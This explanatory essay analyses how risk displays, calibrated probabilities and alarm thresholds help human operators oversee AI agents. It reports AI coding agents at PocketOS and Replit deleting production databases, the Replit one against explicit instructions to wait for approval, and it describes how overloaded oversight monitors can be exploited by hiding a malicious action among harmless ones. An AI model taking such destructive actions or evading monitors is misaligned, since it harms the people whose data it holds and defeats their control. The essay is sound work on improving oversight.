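# Showing projected risks and policy conflicts to a human operator: what makes a display informative or misleading

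## What a risk display shows and how it can fail

A risk display is the part of a control screen that shows what may go wrong if an automated system continues what it is doing. Weather services, air-traffic control rooms and web browsers have them. They now also appear in software for supervising AI agents, which are AI systems that can use tools to do things like run code, change a database or send an email. The operator is the person who watches the system through the display and can approve, stop or change what it does.

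Some operators can do much more than others. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, uses the example of air-traffic controllers who receive recommendations from an AI system. They can accept a recommendation, override it, adjust it, check it with a pilot or supervisor, temporarily switch off part of the system, or refer the matter to technical support. The operator of an AI agent may have only an approval prompt, a dialog that halts the agent until the operator allows or refuses its next action. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) lists other options, including a preview of the agent's plan and a way to pause the agent or take over from it.

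A full risk display has a projection with an uncertainty band, a conflict indicator and a warning. The projection shows what may happen if an action goes ahead, usually with a probability, and the band is the shaded range around it. The conflict indicator marks a broken rule, or a disagreement between rules or between sources of information. The warning is meant to get the operator's attention. Lorrie Cranor, a computer scientist who studies how people respond to security messages, places these messages on a scale from passive, such as an icon that changes colour, to active, such as a browser page that will not load until the user clicks. The same information can be presented at any point on that scale.

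### An agent proposes to delete old customer records

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to maintain its customer database. The agent proposes to permanently delete 40,000 records of people who have bought nothing for six years. Before the command runs, the operator's screen shows an 8% chance that the batch contains records the company still needs, with a shaded band from 3% to 20% and the label "90%". Below that, an amber mark shows that two rules conflict for some of the records. A retention rule requires the company to keep invoices, including the customer details on them, for ten years. An erasure rule requires it to delete personal data it no longer needs. The agent waits for the operator to press one of two buttons, Allow or Refuse.

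The figures are fictional, but agents do delete things they should not. On April 24, 2026, according to Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given*, a coding agent at PocketOS, a small software company, deleted the production database and all its backups in nine seconds with a single call to the cloud provider. SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* (2026) adds that the agent had a routine task in a test environment, and that there was no warning and no human in the loop. So PocketOS had no risk display that could have failed. The OECD incident monitor's entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), reports that the resulting outage lasted 30 hours.

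An earlier case shows why it matters that the agent waits for approval. Fortune (2025) reported that an agent on the coding platform Replit wiped a live database holding data on more than 1,200 executives, despite explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. Such an instruction is only text in the agent's input, so an approval prompt has to block the command itself. If an agent asks only after it has taken an irreversible step, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, calls the interaction "notification rather than control".

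Real organisations face conflicting rules too. Under European data protection law, people can ask an organisation to erase their data, and the organisation can refuse if another law requires it to keep them. During 2025, 32 data protection authorities asked organisations how they handle such requests, and 764 organisations replied. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) coordinated the exercise and published the results in *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026). More than a dozen authorities noted difficulties with the grounds for refusal. Some organisations treated a ground as automatic without looking at the individual case. One could not tell its retention periods apart and applied the longest to everything. The report is good evidence that organisations get this conflict wrong, but it is not a reliable guide to how often, because the authorities chose whom to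 ask in very different ways and most of the organisations they contacted never answered.

It also suggests two additions to the amber mark in the example. The retention rule covers invoices and probably little else in a customer's record, so the operator needs to know which records, and which parts of them, the rules conflict over. The operator also needs an option besides Allow and Refuse, because an organisation that needs time to assess an erasure request can restrict the use of the data in the meantime, as the EDPB points out.

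Few of the actions that agents take appear to be irreversible. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 single actions by agents that run on the company's models. About 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. These are an AI model's estimates from one provider's traffic, and "in the loop" doesn't specify what the person saw. Still, if the share of irreversible actions is anywhere near 0.8%, an operator who had to approve every action would mostly be reviewing reversible ones. This supports the advice in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) to put human decisions at defined points, according to the risk and reversibility of the action, since nobody can approve each step of a long task.

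### What the numbers mean

A probability of 8% means that about eight in a hundred deletions like this one would destroy records the company needs. A single deletion cannot prove the 8% right or wrong, because it either destroys needed records or doesn't. It also matters which event the number refers to, because a delete command can be almost certain to run without error and still destroy an invoice that an auditor asks for in March. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) addresses a similar question for agents in general and proposes that the confidence an agent attaches to a step should reflect the chance that the whole task succeeds, because several different steps may be acceptable at any point and only the final result can be clearly judged.

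The base rate is how often the harmful event occurs among all cases. If two in a hundred of the company's past clean-ups destroyed something it needed, the base rate is 2%, and the 8% on the screen puts this batch at four times the usual risk. An operator who does not know the base rate cannot tell whether 8% is high.

The band from 3% to 20% is an interval around a probability. A more familiar interval surrounds a quantity, as in a forecast that tomorrow's low will be between 1 and 9 degrees, where nine in ten such forecasts prove correct. An interval around a probability is harder to understand because it describes a group of cases. If someone followed up a large number of deletions like this one, the share that went wrong should be between 3% and 20%, and nine in ten bands of this kind should contain the true share. An operator in a hurry could easily misread the band as meaning that the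 company will lose between 3% and 20% of the 40,000 records.

Stated probabilities are calibrated when they match how often the events happen, so events given a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. AI agents have done badly on this. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three AI models 100 programming tasks. A second agent running the same model then reviewed each solution and estimated the chance that it was correct. With GPT-5.2-Codex, the estimates averaged 73%, but only 35% of the solutions worked. With Gemini 3 Pro, the estimates averaged 77%, and 22% of the solutions worked.

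A well-calibrated display can still be uninformative. A screen that showed 2% for every clean-up would be perfectly calibrated, since 2% is the base rate, but it would never help anyone tell a dangerous batch from a harmless one. The same experiment produced a similar result. A standard statistical correction brought the GPT reviewer's numbers almost exactly into line with the real success rate, but it left the ranking of solutions unchanged. In a random pair of one working and one failed solution, the working one had the higher number only about 58% of the time. Chance would give 50%, and with 100 tasks the difference could be luck.

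### Four links between the screen and the decision

The display in the example helps only if the number is right, the operator looks at the drawing and reads it correctly, and the decision responds to what it shows. Any of these conditions can fail while the others hold. The idea of treating them as a chain comes from research on warnings. Cranor's *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop* follows a security message from its appearance on the screen through noticing, understanding and motivation to the user's ability to act, and examines each stage separately as a possible cause of failure.

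The number is the link that the operator can do least about. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) tested three ways of getting agents to state their confidence, and in all three the stated confidence exceeded the actual success rate. The paper concludes that such scores help to rank cases but need correction before anyone reads them as probabilities. The results of Kaddour and colleagues are somewhat less encouraging about ranking. Some displays don't use probabilities. *AURA* (2025) describes software that scores an agent's proposed action along several dimensions of risk, combines the scores into one figure, and presents it with a breakdown and charts. The combined score is not a frequency, so it can't be checked against a count of losses until someone has worked out which scores correspond to which loss rates. For a conflict indicator, the same link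 concerns whether the mark appears when, and only when, the rules actually conflict.

An operator can misread a correct number because of how it is drawn. They may mistake the band for a share of the records, or they may not understand the symbols. Cranor cites user studies in which most people did not understand their web browsers' security symbols and pop-up warnings.

A display also fails when the operator doesn't look at it. Some participants in the studies that Cranor reviews had never noticed the lock icon that marks an encrypted web page, and in an eye-tracking study, most people did not look for it. Habituation, the weakening of a person's response to a warning they see repeatedly, makes this worse. An operator who has clicked Allow on two hundred harmless clean-ups is likely to look less carefully at the next request.

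Finally, an operator may see the 8%, understand it, and approve just as they would have without it. Perhaps the last five warnings were false, the storage bill is due, or nobody has told them what level of risk is too high. It may also be that refusing would break the erasure rule and the screen only lets them approve or refuse.

Experimenters can partly separate these failures. *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) compares the people in a study with an imaginary decision maker who makes perfect use of the same chart. Part of people's shortfall, the "belief loss", arises because they respond the same way to charts with different content. The rest, the "optimization loss", arises because people who tell the charts apart still choose badly. These two losses do not quite match the four links. Someone who never looked at the chart and someone who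 could not read it both respond the same way to every chart, so both failures count as belief loss. But someone who reads every 8% as 20% still tells the charts apart, so that misreading counts as optimization loss.

Different kinds of evidence therefore bear on different links.

| Link | Evidence that can show a break | What that evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The number | Comparison of projections with outcomes; tests of conflict-finding tools on cases with known answers | Whether any operator understands or uses the result |
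| The reading | Controlled experiments with questions about charts | Whether the same people would look at the chart at work |
| The look | Eye tracking; experiments with repeated warnings; logs of deployed systems | Why people skipped it, and what they would have decided otherwise |
| The decision | Experiments in which choices have consequences, with and without the display | Whether behaviour with small stakes carries over to large ones |

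Decision theory and detection theory can be used to calculate the most that a perfect operator could gain from a display, which sets an upper limit on the gains to expect in experiments. Accident records cover all four links in real conditions, but they rarely show which link failed, and they leave out the days when nothing went wrong. Surveys and interviews can help explain why operators ignore a display, but they are weak evidence on whether it improves decisions, because operators may like a display that has no effect on what they decide.

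### When a display is informative

A display is informative if the operator makes better decisions with it than without it. A display with correct numbers and a clear drawing can still fail this test. The meteorologist Allan Murphy, who wrote that "forecasts possess no intrinsic value", drew this distinction for weather forecasts in *What is a good forecast?* (1993). He separated a forecast's consistency with the forecaster's own judgment, its quality (how well it matched the weather), and its value (how much it benefited people who used it to make decisions).

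Deciding better means both stopping mistaken actions and letting sound ones proceed. In *ReplayRCA* (2026), a test in which one AI model supervises another, the supervisor may let an irreversible action proceed or replace it. The supervisor is told that intervening on an agent that was going to succeed counts against it, as does letting an agent make a mistake. A human operator can make the same two errors. If a display were so alarming that the operator refused every deletion, no needed records would be lost, but the company would keep personal data that it has a duty to erase.

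An operator with no display still knows something, at least roughly how often clean-ups go wrong, so a display should be judged against that knowledge. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, use decision theory to apply this standard to forecasts from the European weather centre ECMWF. A forecast scores zero if its user does no better than someone who knows only how often the event usually happens. For rain over Europe in the summer of 2014, the centre's single best-guess forecast had no value for users whose precautions cost very little or very much compared with the loss they prevented. Forecasts with probabilities helped a much wider range of users. The same display can therefore be informative for one operator and useless to another with different stakes.

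Even a display that is always correct can be useless. Wu and colleagues imagine someone who decides each day whether to salt a car park. The expected low is always 5 degrees, but the spread of possible lows varies from day to day. A chart of the expected low alone would be accurate every day but would never give them a reason to change their decision. With a chart that also included the spread, they could identify the days when frost is likely enough to justify salting.

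## What theory requires of a projection and of a warning

Someone deciding whether to salt a car park needs a forecast that differs between dangerous days and harmless ones, and needs to know how likely frost has to be before salting is worth the money. Statisticians and meteorologists have turned both needs into exact requirements for projections, and signal detection theory provides similar requirements for warnings. The calculations assume an operator who reads every number correctly and always takes the cheaper option. Real operators often do worse, so the results are upper limits on their performance.

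### Calibration, coverage and sharpness

Calibration applies to stated probabilities, and coverage is the equivalent for bands. A 90% band has the right coverage if nine in ten outcomes fall inside it. *Verifying probabilistic forecasts* (Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, 2004) calls a forecasting method sharp if its bands are narrower on average than those of a naive forecast.

Suppose the company's database usually slows down after a clean-up, and nine in ten slowdowns last between 2 and 40 minutes. A display that always shows "2 to 40 minutes" has perfect coverage but doesn't help anyone decide whether to run today's clean-up before lunch. A display that shows 5 to 9 minutes today and 25 to 38 tomorrow would help, provided nine in ten outcomes still fall inside its bands.

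Coverage alone is a weak test. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) showed this in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* with a simulation of 10,000 forecasts. Each time, the computer drew a number to represent the current state of the weather, then an outcome near that number. Four imaginary forecasters predicted the outcome.

| Forecaster | Method | Outcomes inside the 90% band | Average width of the band |
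|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | Uses the current state correctly | 90.0% | 3.29 |
| Climatological | Ignores the current state and always gives the long-run distribution | 90.7% | 4.65 |
| Unfocused | Blends the correct forecast with one shifted up or down at random | 90.1% | 3.68 |
| Hamill's | Picks at random from three flawed forecasts: one too high, one too low, one too spread out | 89.5% | 3.62 |

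All four pass a coverage check, although every forecast by the last two is wrong. They differ in the width of their bands. The paper's advice is to look for the sharpest forecasts among those that are calibrated. Forecasting methods can be just as hard to tell apart by coverage on real data. In 5,136 forecasts of wind speed at a wind farm in the north-western United States, the 90% bands of three competing methods contained 89.2%, 90.4% and 88.4% of the outcomes.

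A better check records where in the forecast distribution each outcome falls. The bands are too narrow if outcomes land near the edges too often, and too wide if they bunch in the middle.

### The Brier score

The most common single score for probabilities is the Brier score. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If the screen shows an 8% chance that the deletion will destroy needed records and it doesn't, the score for that case is 0.08 squared, or 0.0064. If it does, the score is 0.92 squared, or about 0.85.

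Allan Murphy split the score into three parts in 1973, and Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives a short derivation:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability, despite its name, is a penalty. It equals the improvement in the score from replacing each displayed number with the rate at which the event happened when the screen showed that number. A calibrated display has a reliability of zero. Resolution measures how far those rates differ from the base rate, so a display that shows the same number for every action has zero resolution. Uncertainty is the base rate multiplied by one minus the base rate. It depends only on the events, so no display can change it.

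In these terms, the statistical correction that Kaddour and colleagues applied to the GPT reviewer removed nearly all of the reliability penalty but could not add resolution.

Many papers on AI systems report the expected calibration error, the average gap between the stated probability and the real rate. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) points out that tiny changes in the predictions can change this error sharply. For example, if 900 actions each carry a 0.5% risk and 100 each carry a 10% risk, the average risk is 1.45%, and a display that shows 1.45% for every action has a calibration error of zero. If the display instead showed 1.44% for the safer group and 1.46% for the riskier one, no operator would notice, but the error would rise to 1.7 percentage points. Neither a low error nor a high one is therefore enough to judge whether a display is useful.

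### The probability at which stopping pays

Suppose that stopping an action costs C, whether or not the action would have done harm, and that harm costs L. If the operator stops the action, they pay C. If they approve it and the probability of harm is p, they pay p × L on average. Stopping is cheaper when p × L is greater than C, which means when

p > C / L

This ratio is the decision threshold. Richardson derives it for weather forecasts in *Predictability and economic value*, using a model that goes back to the early twentieth century in that field. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (2025) states that if the probability is calibrated, acting only when it is above the threshold keeps losses lowest. If stopping prevents only part of the damage, L is that part.

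In practice the thresholds are often low. Studies that Richardson cites put the ratio of cost to loss at 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for protecting orchards, and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. If stopping the customer-database clean-up costs 200 and the loss is 10,000, the threshold is 2%. At a projected risk of 8%, the operator should refuse the clean-up, even though it would probably cause no loss.

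Richardson names two simplifications in the rule. It expresses every consequence in money, and it assumes that the operator cares only about average cost over many decisions. A company that a single loss could bankrupt should stop at a lower probability than the rule gives. If a refusal would break the erasure rule, C is higher than the cost of the delay alone, which raises the probability at which the operator should stop.

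A band around a probability can help an operator decide whether to check before acting, because it shows whether the true risk might be on the other side of the threshold. An operator who has to choose now and wants to minimise average loss needs only the probability. Suppose the screen shows 3%, so stopping is the better choice, at a loss of 200. The true risk is equally likely to be 0.5% or 5.5%, and a check would reveal which. Half the time the operator would then approve, at an expected loss of 50, and half the time they would stop, at a loss of 200. The average is 125, so the check is worth up to 75. If the true risk had to be between 2.5% and 3.5%, no result could change the decision and the check would be worth nothing.

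The same goes for the 8% on the example screen. Its band runs from 3% to 20%, entirely above the 2% threshold, so narrowing the band would not change the answer unless the true risk is outside it.

### What a projection is worth

The value of information is the amount by which it reduces the expected cost of a decision. In the example of 1,000 actions above, an operator without a display cannot tell the two groups apart and knows only the average risk of 1.45%. That is below the 2% threshold, so they approve everything. On average, 14.5 actions go wrong, at a cost of 145,000.

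With a calibrated display, the operator stops the 100 risky actions, which costs 20,000. They approve the other 900, of which 4.5 go wrong on average, at a cost of 45,000. The total is 65,000, which is 80,000 less than without the display.

| What the display shows | What the operator does | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Approves all 1,000 | 145,000 |
| 0.5% for the safer group, 10% for the riskier group | Stops the 100 risky actions | 65,000 |
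| 0.5% for the safer group, 1% for the riskier group | Approves all 1,000 | 145,000 |
| 5% for every action | Stops all 1,000 | 200,000 |
| Exactly which actions would do harm | Stops only those | 2,900 |

The display that shows 1% for the riskier group ranks the actions perfectly but is worth nothing, because both of its numbers are below the threshold. Recalibrating it would restore the full 80,000. If it had shown 4% instead of 1%, it would still have been badly calibrated, but the operator would have made all the right decisions. For a given operator, an error in the number matters only when it puts an action on the wrong side of the threshold.

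The display that shows 5% for every action is worse than no display. An operator who knew the base rate would do better to ignore it. But they might never find out that the 5% is wrong, since an action that never runs has no outcome to compare it with.

*Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (Raeth and Ludwig, 2025) describes a test that catches one of these two failures. It compares the cost a forecast implies with the actual cost of following it. The 1% display fails because it implies a cost of 55,000 and the actual cost is 145,000. But the 5% display passes, because the implied and actual costs of stopping everything are both 200,000. Raeth and Ludwig therefore require both a small gap and a low actual cost.

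The value of the calibrated display depends on the operator's threshold. With or without the display, an operator with a threshold below 0.5% should stop everything, and one with a threshold above 10% should approve everything. Richardson measures value as a share of what perfect foresight would save, and by that measure the display's value is 56% at a threshold of 2%.

Measured by the Brier score, however, the calibrated display is only about 6% better than one that always shows the base rate (0.0135 against 0.0143). Richardson found the same contrast between score and value in real forecasts of heavy rain five days ahead, an event with a base rate of 2%. The forecasts had a Brier-based score of 0.06, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than the base rate, but the users who gained most got about 60% of the value of perfect forecasts. The score is so low because it equals the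 average value for hypothetical users whose thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and forecasts of a rare event almost never reach most of those thresholds. Someone who judges a display for rare harms by its Brier score could therefore reject a good one.

Calibration gives some protection when nobody knows the operators' thresholds. According to *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025), acting on calibrated forecasts is never worse on average than acting on the base rate. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) adds that if a forecast is miscalibrated, taking it at face value leads to a loss for at least one possible decision. The largest such loss across all possible decisions can measure how bad the miscalibration is, an idea the paper credits to Hu and Wu (2024).

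A calibrated forecast can be less useful than a miscalibrated one. Feng, Qian and Tang (2025), in *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?*, imagine a place where it rains on half of all days. One forecaster always gives a 50% chance of rain and is perfectly calibrated. Another predicts rain or no rain with certainty on 99% of days and is always right on those days. On the rest, it says 49% when the real frequency is 51%, or 51% when it is 49%. The second forecaster is slightly miscalibrated but at least as useful as the first for every possible decision.

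One calibrated forecast is more informative than another, by a criterion from the statistician David Blackwell's work in the 1950s, if it serves every decision maker at least as well. Such cases are uncommon, because in many pairs each forecast is better for some users. Raeth and Ludwig found something similar when they compared a conventional weather model with a machine-learning one on protecting crops from frost, protecting people from heat, and selling wind power in advance. The better model could change even between similar tasks. They invented the cost figures because they found no published ones, and they assumed perfect decision makers. Their result is still a reason to test a projection at the threshold its operator will use before relying on a general accuracy score.

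### What an uncertainty band leaves out

Suppose the company has run 200 clean-ups and four of them destroyed needed records. The estimated risk is 2%, and a standard 95% interval runs from about 0.5% to 5%. The interval accounts for chance, because a true rate of 1% or 4% could also have produced four failures in 200 cases. But it assumes that the next clean-up is like the earlier ones. If the company connected a new billing system last week that looks up old customer records, the risk may be far higher, but the calculation gives the same interval.

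A record with no failures doesn't prove much either. If none of the 200 clean-ups had failed, the data would still be compatible with a risk of 1.5%. Ruling out a risk above 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 3,000 clean-ups without a failure.

A band also covers only the events that someone thought to include, so a projection can have perfect calibration and coverage for one event and still leave out the worst thing that could happen. In the example, the number is the chance that the batch contains records the company still needs. It does not account for the possibility that the command also deletes the backups, as happened at PocketOS.

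Models of AI risk have both problems. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026), for instance, proposes a statistical model that continually estimates the risk from a deployed AI system. The model cannot observe risk directly, so it infers risk from the system's behaviour and attributes it to three sources: the data, the hardware and the AI model itself. Banerjee and Raju leave external tools, human oversight and interactions between AI systems to possible extensions, and they prove their guarantees under stated assumptions. For an agent with access to a production database, external tools may be the main danger, but an uncertainty band from the three-source model would not account for them separately, however carefully it was computed.

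When a display shows the expected error rate over the next 24 hours with a shaded 90% band, the 90% usually applies to each hour separately. The chance that the actual rate stays inside the band for all 24 hours is lower, and would be only 8% if the hours were independent. Neighbouring hours tend to resemble each other, so the real figure would be higher, but an operator who sees the rate leave the band once in a day has not necessarily found a fault.

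### How many flags are right

A warning turns a probability into a yes or a no. Its recall is the share of dangerous actions that it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that it flags. What the operator wants to know is its precision, the share of flagged actions that are dangerous. Bayes' rule connects them:

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

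If 100 of 100,000 actions are dangerous, a monitor with a recall of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5% flags 90 of the dangerous actions and 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 90 of its 5,085 flags, or 1.8%, are right. With a false alarm rate of 0.1%, it would flag only about 100 harmless actions, and 47% of its flags would be right.

Most of the false alarms come from the sheer number of harmless actions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) calculates that even a 1% false alarm rate means 10,000 false alarms per million harmless actions. Weather researchers sometimes use "false alarm rate" for the share of warnings that are wrong. By that definition, the first monitor's rate is 98%, not 5%, so it helps to ask vendors which definition they use.

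If stopping an action costs 200 and harm costs 10,000, an operator should stop actions with a risk above 2%. A flag from the first monitor raises the probability of danger from 0.1% to 1.8%, which is still below that threshold, so the operator should approve the action. Stopping every flagged action would bring the total cost to 1,117,000, compared with 1,000,000 for approving everything.

The monitor may still be useful if the operator has an option that incurs a smaller loss than stopping the action. Suppose the operator can read the agent's trace, at a loss of 20, and learn for certain whether the action is dangerous. Checking every flagged action and stopping the 90 dangerous ones reduces the total loss to about 220,000. A low-precision warning can therefore justify checking an action even when it doesn't justify stopping it, but a screen with only Allow and Refuse doesn't let the operator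 check first.

### Moving the alarm threshold

Signal detection theory describes a monitor by two separate properties, its sensitivity and its alarm threshold. The monitor gives each action a suspicion score. Dangerous actions tend to score higher than safe ones, but the two groups overlap. Sensitivity is the distance between the groups, and the alarm threshold is the score above which the monitor raises a flag. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, which applies the theory to aircraft collision alerts, notes that this threshold sets the balance between missed events and false alerts.

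Lowering a monitor's threshold produces more correct flags but also more false alarms. If the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width, the first monitor has a sensitivity of about 2.9 standard deviations. The table shows three possible settings for this monitor, followed by a better monitor.

| Monitor and setting | Dangerous actions flagged, out of 100 | False alarms, out of 99,900 | Precision | Cost if the operator stops every flagged action |
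|---|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor, low threshold | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% | 1,117,000 |
| First monitor, cheapest threshold | 67 | 632 | 10% | 472,000 |
| First monitor, high threshold | 43 | 100 | 30% | 594,000 |
| Better monitor, sensitivity 4.4 | 90 | 100 | 47% | 138,000 |

Raising the first monitor's threshold can reduce its false alarms to 100, but it then misses more than half of the dangerous actions. Only a more sensitive monitor gets 90% recall with so few false alarms. A vendor who quotes only recall or only the false-alarm rate therefore gives little information about how well a monitor works.

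Even at the setting that minimizes the combined harm from losses and stops, nine in ten flags are false. When a loss is fifty times as bad as a stop, it is worth stopping many harmless actions to prevent one harmful one. But people stop responding to warnings that are usually wrong.

In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, Roulston and Smith estimate that the villagers in Aesop's fable should have turned out for any wolf with a probability above 10%, so as many as nine in ten of the boy's cries could have been false without his doing anything wrong. They then assume that fewer people obey warnings as the threshold, the probability at which the forecaster issues a warning, falls. In their simplest version, the share of people who obey equals the threshold. The best threshold for a precaution that costs little relative to the loss it could prevent is then about 58%, however small the ratio of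 cost to loss. Britain's weather service used 60% for early warnings of severe weather.

The model's curve for obedience is invented, and this version also assumes that all forecast probabilities are equally common. When events were rare and users were very intolerant, adjusting the threshold reduced costs by less than 5%. The model gives a reason to raise alarm thresholds above C/L, but the right amount depends on how real people respond, which the calculation cannot determine.

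### Graded warnings

A binary alarm looks the same whether the suspicion score is just above its threshold or far beyond it. A likelihood alarm has several levels, such as yellow for "possible" and red for "probable", so it shows some of that difference. The extra information is useful if the levels fall on different sides of the operator's decision threshold.

Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested likelihood alarms in 1988. Participants performed a tracking task while also deciding whether four numbers on a display came from a signal, and a simulated monitoring system indicated how likely a signal was. The researchers concluded that likelihood alarms can help people divide their attention between tasks and don't necessarily add to the load.

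The theory can be compared with what people did in a later experiment. In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk asked 44 students to run a simulated chemical plant. The students had to order supplies while deciding whether to repair containers that an alarm system flagged. Three in ten containers were faulty. Every system raised 68 alerts per 100 containers and had the same sensitivity. With the binary alarm, 43% of alerts were correct. The three-stage system split the same alerts into red ones, which were correct 88% of the time, and yellow ones, which were correct 29% of the time. In the four-stage system, the figures were 88% for red, 50% for amber and 18% for yellow. Both stage counts include a green "all clear".

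The students lost two points for every wrong decision, whether they repaired a good container or ignored a faulty one. Leaving aside the time a repair took, they should therefore have repaired a container only if it was more than 50% likely to be faulty. Binary alarms were right 43% of the time, so an ideal operator would ignore them all and make about 29 errors in response to the 68 alerts. With the three-stage system, the same operator would repair on red and ignore yellow, making about 17 errors. The four-stage system would not reduce that number, because amber alerts were right exactly half the time, so repairing and ignoring would be wrong equally often.

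The students made fewer wrong decisions with three stages than with the binary alarm, as the theory predicts, but they made even fewer with four. The gain came from fewer unnecessary repairs, and Wiczorek and colleagues found no significant difference in missed faults. They suggest that students may have treated yellow in the four-stage system as green, in which case a binary alarm with a higher threshold might have worked just as well. The calculation supports this reading, because the fourth stage gave an ideal operator no extra useful information, and it may only have made the unreliable alerts easier to ignore.

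For an AI agent with a decision threshold of 2%, a useful set of levels would need a boundary near 2%. A display that turned amber at 20% and red at 60% would show a 3% risk and a 0.1% risk in the same colour, even though only the 3% risk exceeds the threshold.

### Attention as a limited resource

The calculation for checking 5,085 traces assumed that the last one is read as carefully as the first. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) drops this assumption. In its simulation, an AI guard scores 125 actions by a coding agent and sends the riskier ones to a reviewer. The reviewer judges perfectly up to a fixed number of reviews. After that, each review lowers the chance of catching a dangerous action by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%.

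Sending the reviewer only some of the actions let fewer dangerous ones through than sending all of them. With a capacity of 25 reviews, the share of dangerous actions that got through fell from 57% when every action was sent to 42% when 64% were sent. With a capacity of 50, it fell from 39% when every action was sent to 22% when 72% were sent. An attacker could exploit a guard that sends on too many requests by hiding a malicious action behind harmless ones. When the guard sent on 88% of routine requests, a malicious action hidden behind 50 harmless ones had a 40% chance of approval. When the guard sent on only 26%, the chance stayed at zero until there were about 100 harmless requests.

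Turan says that the result follows from the simulation's assumption about fatigue and is not a finding about people. The percentages shouldn't be used to set review rates. The simulation does show that reviewing more actions can let more dangerous ones through if attention declines in roughly this way. Experiments are needed to find out how early it declines.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a 2025 study in which sending selected cases to humans caught about 15% more true problems than having them oversee everything, at a false alarm rate of 1%. The gain may not hold at other settings. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, one needed humans to review 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%, so accuracy alone is a poor guide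 to how much of an operator's time a system will take.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum review load for each person. If requests exceed it, the organisation should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. The paper also suggests planting known errors among the requests to measure how many the reviewers catch. That would replace Turan's assumed fatigue curve with one measured on the actual reviewers.

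### When people disagree about what is risky

To calculate precision and recall, someone must decide which actions were actually dangerous. A deletion may turn out to have been dangerous when an auditor asks for a deleted invoice. Many other actions never produce such evidence, so people have to label them by judgment.

Turan examined how closely reviewers agree on such judgments. Three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance, sorted 125 actions into safe, needing approval, and forbidden. The actions included many hard cases, such as installing a software package or deploying code to a test environment. The reviewers' agreement had a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, while the cautious reviewer called 45 safe.

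These reviewers were AI models playing assigned characters, so the figure does not estimate how much human experts disagree. Turan chose characters with different attitudes to risk, so some disagreement was bound to follow. Turan scored the guard against one person's labels, and the majority verdict of the three reviewers matched those labels only 74% of the time.

Much of this disagreement could exist even if everyone agreed on the facts. Two operators may both believe that an action has a 5% chance of causing an outage. If one has a decision threshold of 2% and the other 10%, the first will call it risky and the second won't, and both can be right given what they each stand to lose. Turan found the disagreement concentrated on tolerance for risk, which fits this explanation. A label such as "high risk" combines a probability with somebody's threshold, usually without showing whose. A display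 of "5% chance of an outage longer than an hour" lets operators apply their own thresholds, and after enough such actions someone can check whether about 5% of them caused such an outage.

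## Experiments on reading uncertainty bands and probabilities

The calculations so far assume that the operator correctly interprets a band or a percentage. Researchers in psychology and data visualization have tested this by showing people charts and asking questions about them. Many participants were students or online volunteers, but some were scientists who publish such charts.

### Scientists and error bars

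An error bar is a line through a plotted value that marks a range around it. In *Researchers misunderstand confidence intervals and standard error bars*, Belia, Fidler and colleagues (2005) asked published researchers in psychology, behavioural neuroscience and medicine to adjust an online figure showing two averages with error bars. The researchers had to place the averages so that the difference was just statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large 5% of the time. Of the 473 respondents, only 22% came within a factor of two of the correct distance, according to *Error bars* (Krzywinski and Altman, 2013).

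The right distance depends on the kind of bar. A standard deviation bar shows how widely individual values vary. A standard error bar shows how precise the estimate of the average is, so it shrinks with more data. A 95% confidence interval also describes the average, but it is usually about twice as long as a standard error bar, and 95% of intervals built this way contain the true average. Krzywinski and Altman calculate that when two standard error bars just touch, with ten values in each group, chance alone would produce a difference that large 17% of the time. When two 95% confidence intervals just touch, it would do so 0.5% of the time. Many of the researchers in the 2005 study did not properly distinguish standard error bars from confidence intervals.

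Two 95% confidence intervals can overlap by as much as half and still indicate a significant difference. Operators can miss this because they compare bands but seldom test for significance. For example, if a screen shows overlapping bands for the projected costs of deleting and archiving old customer records, an operator might conclude that the costs don't differ, even when the difference is significant.

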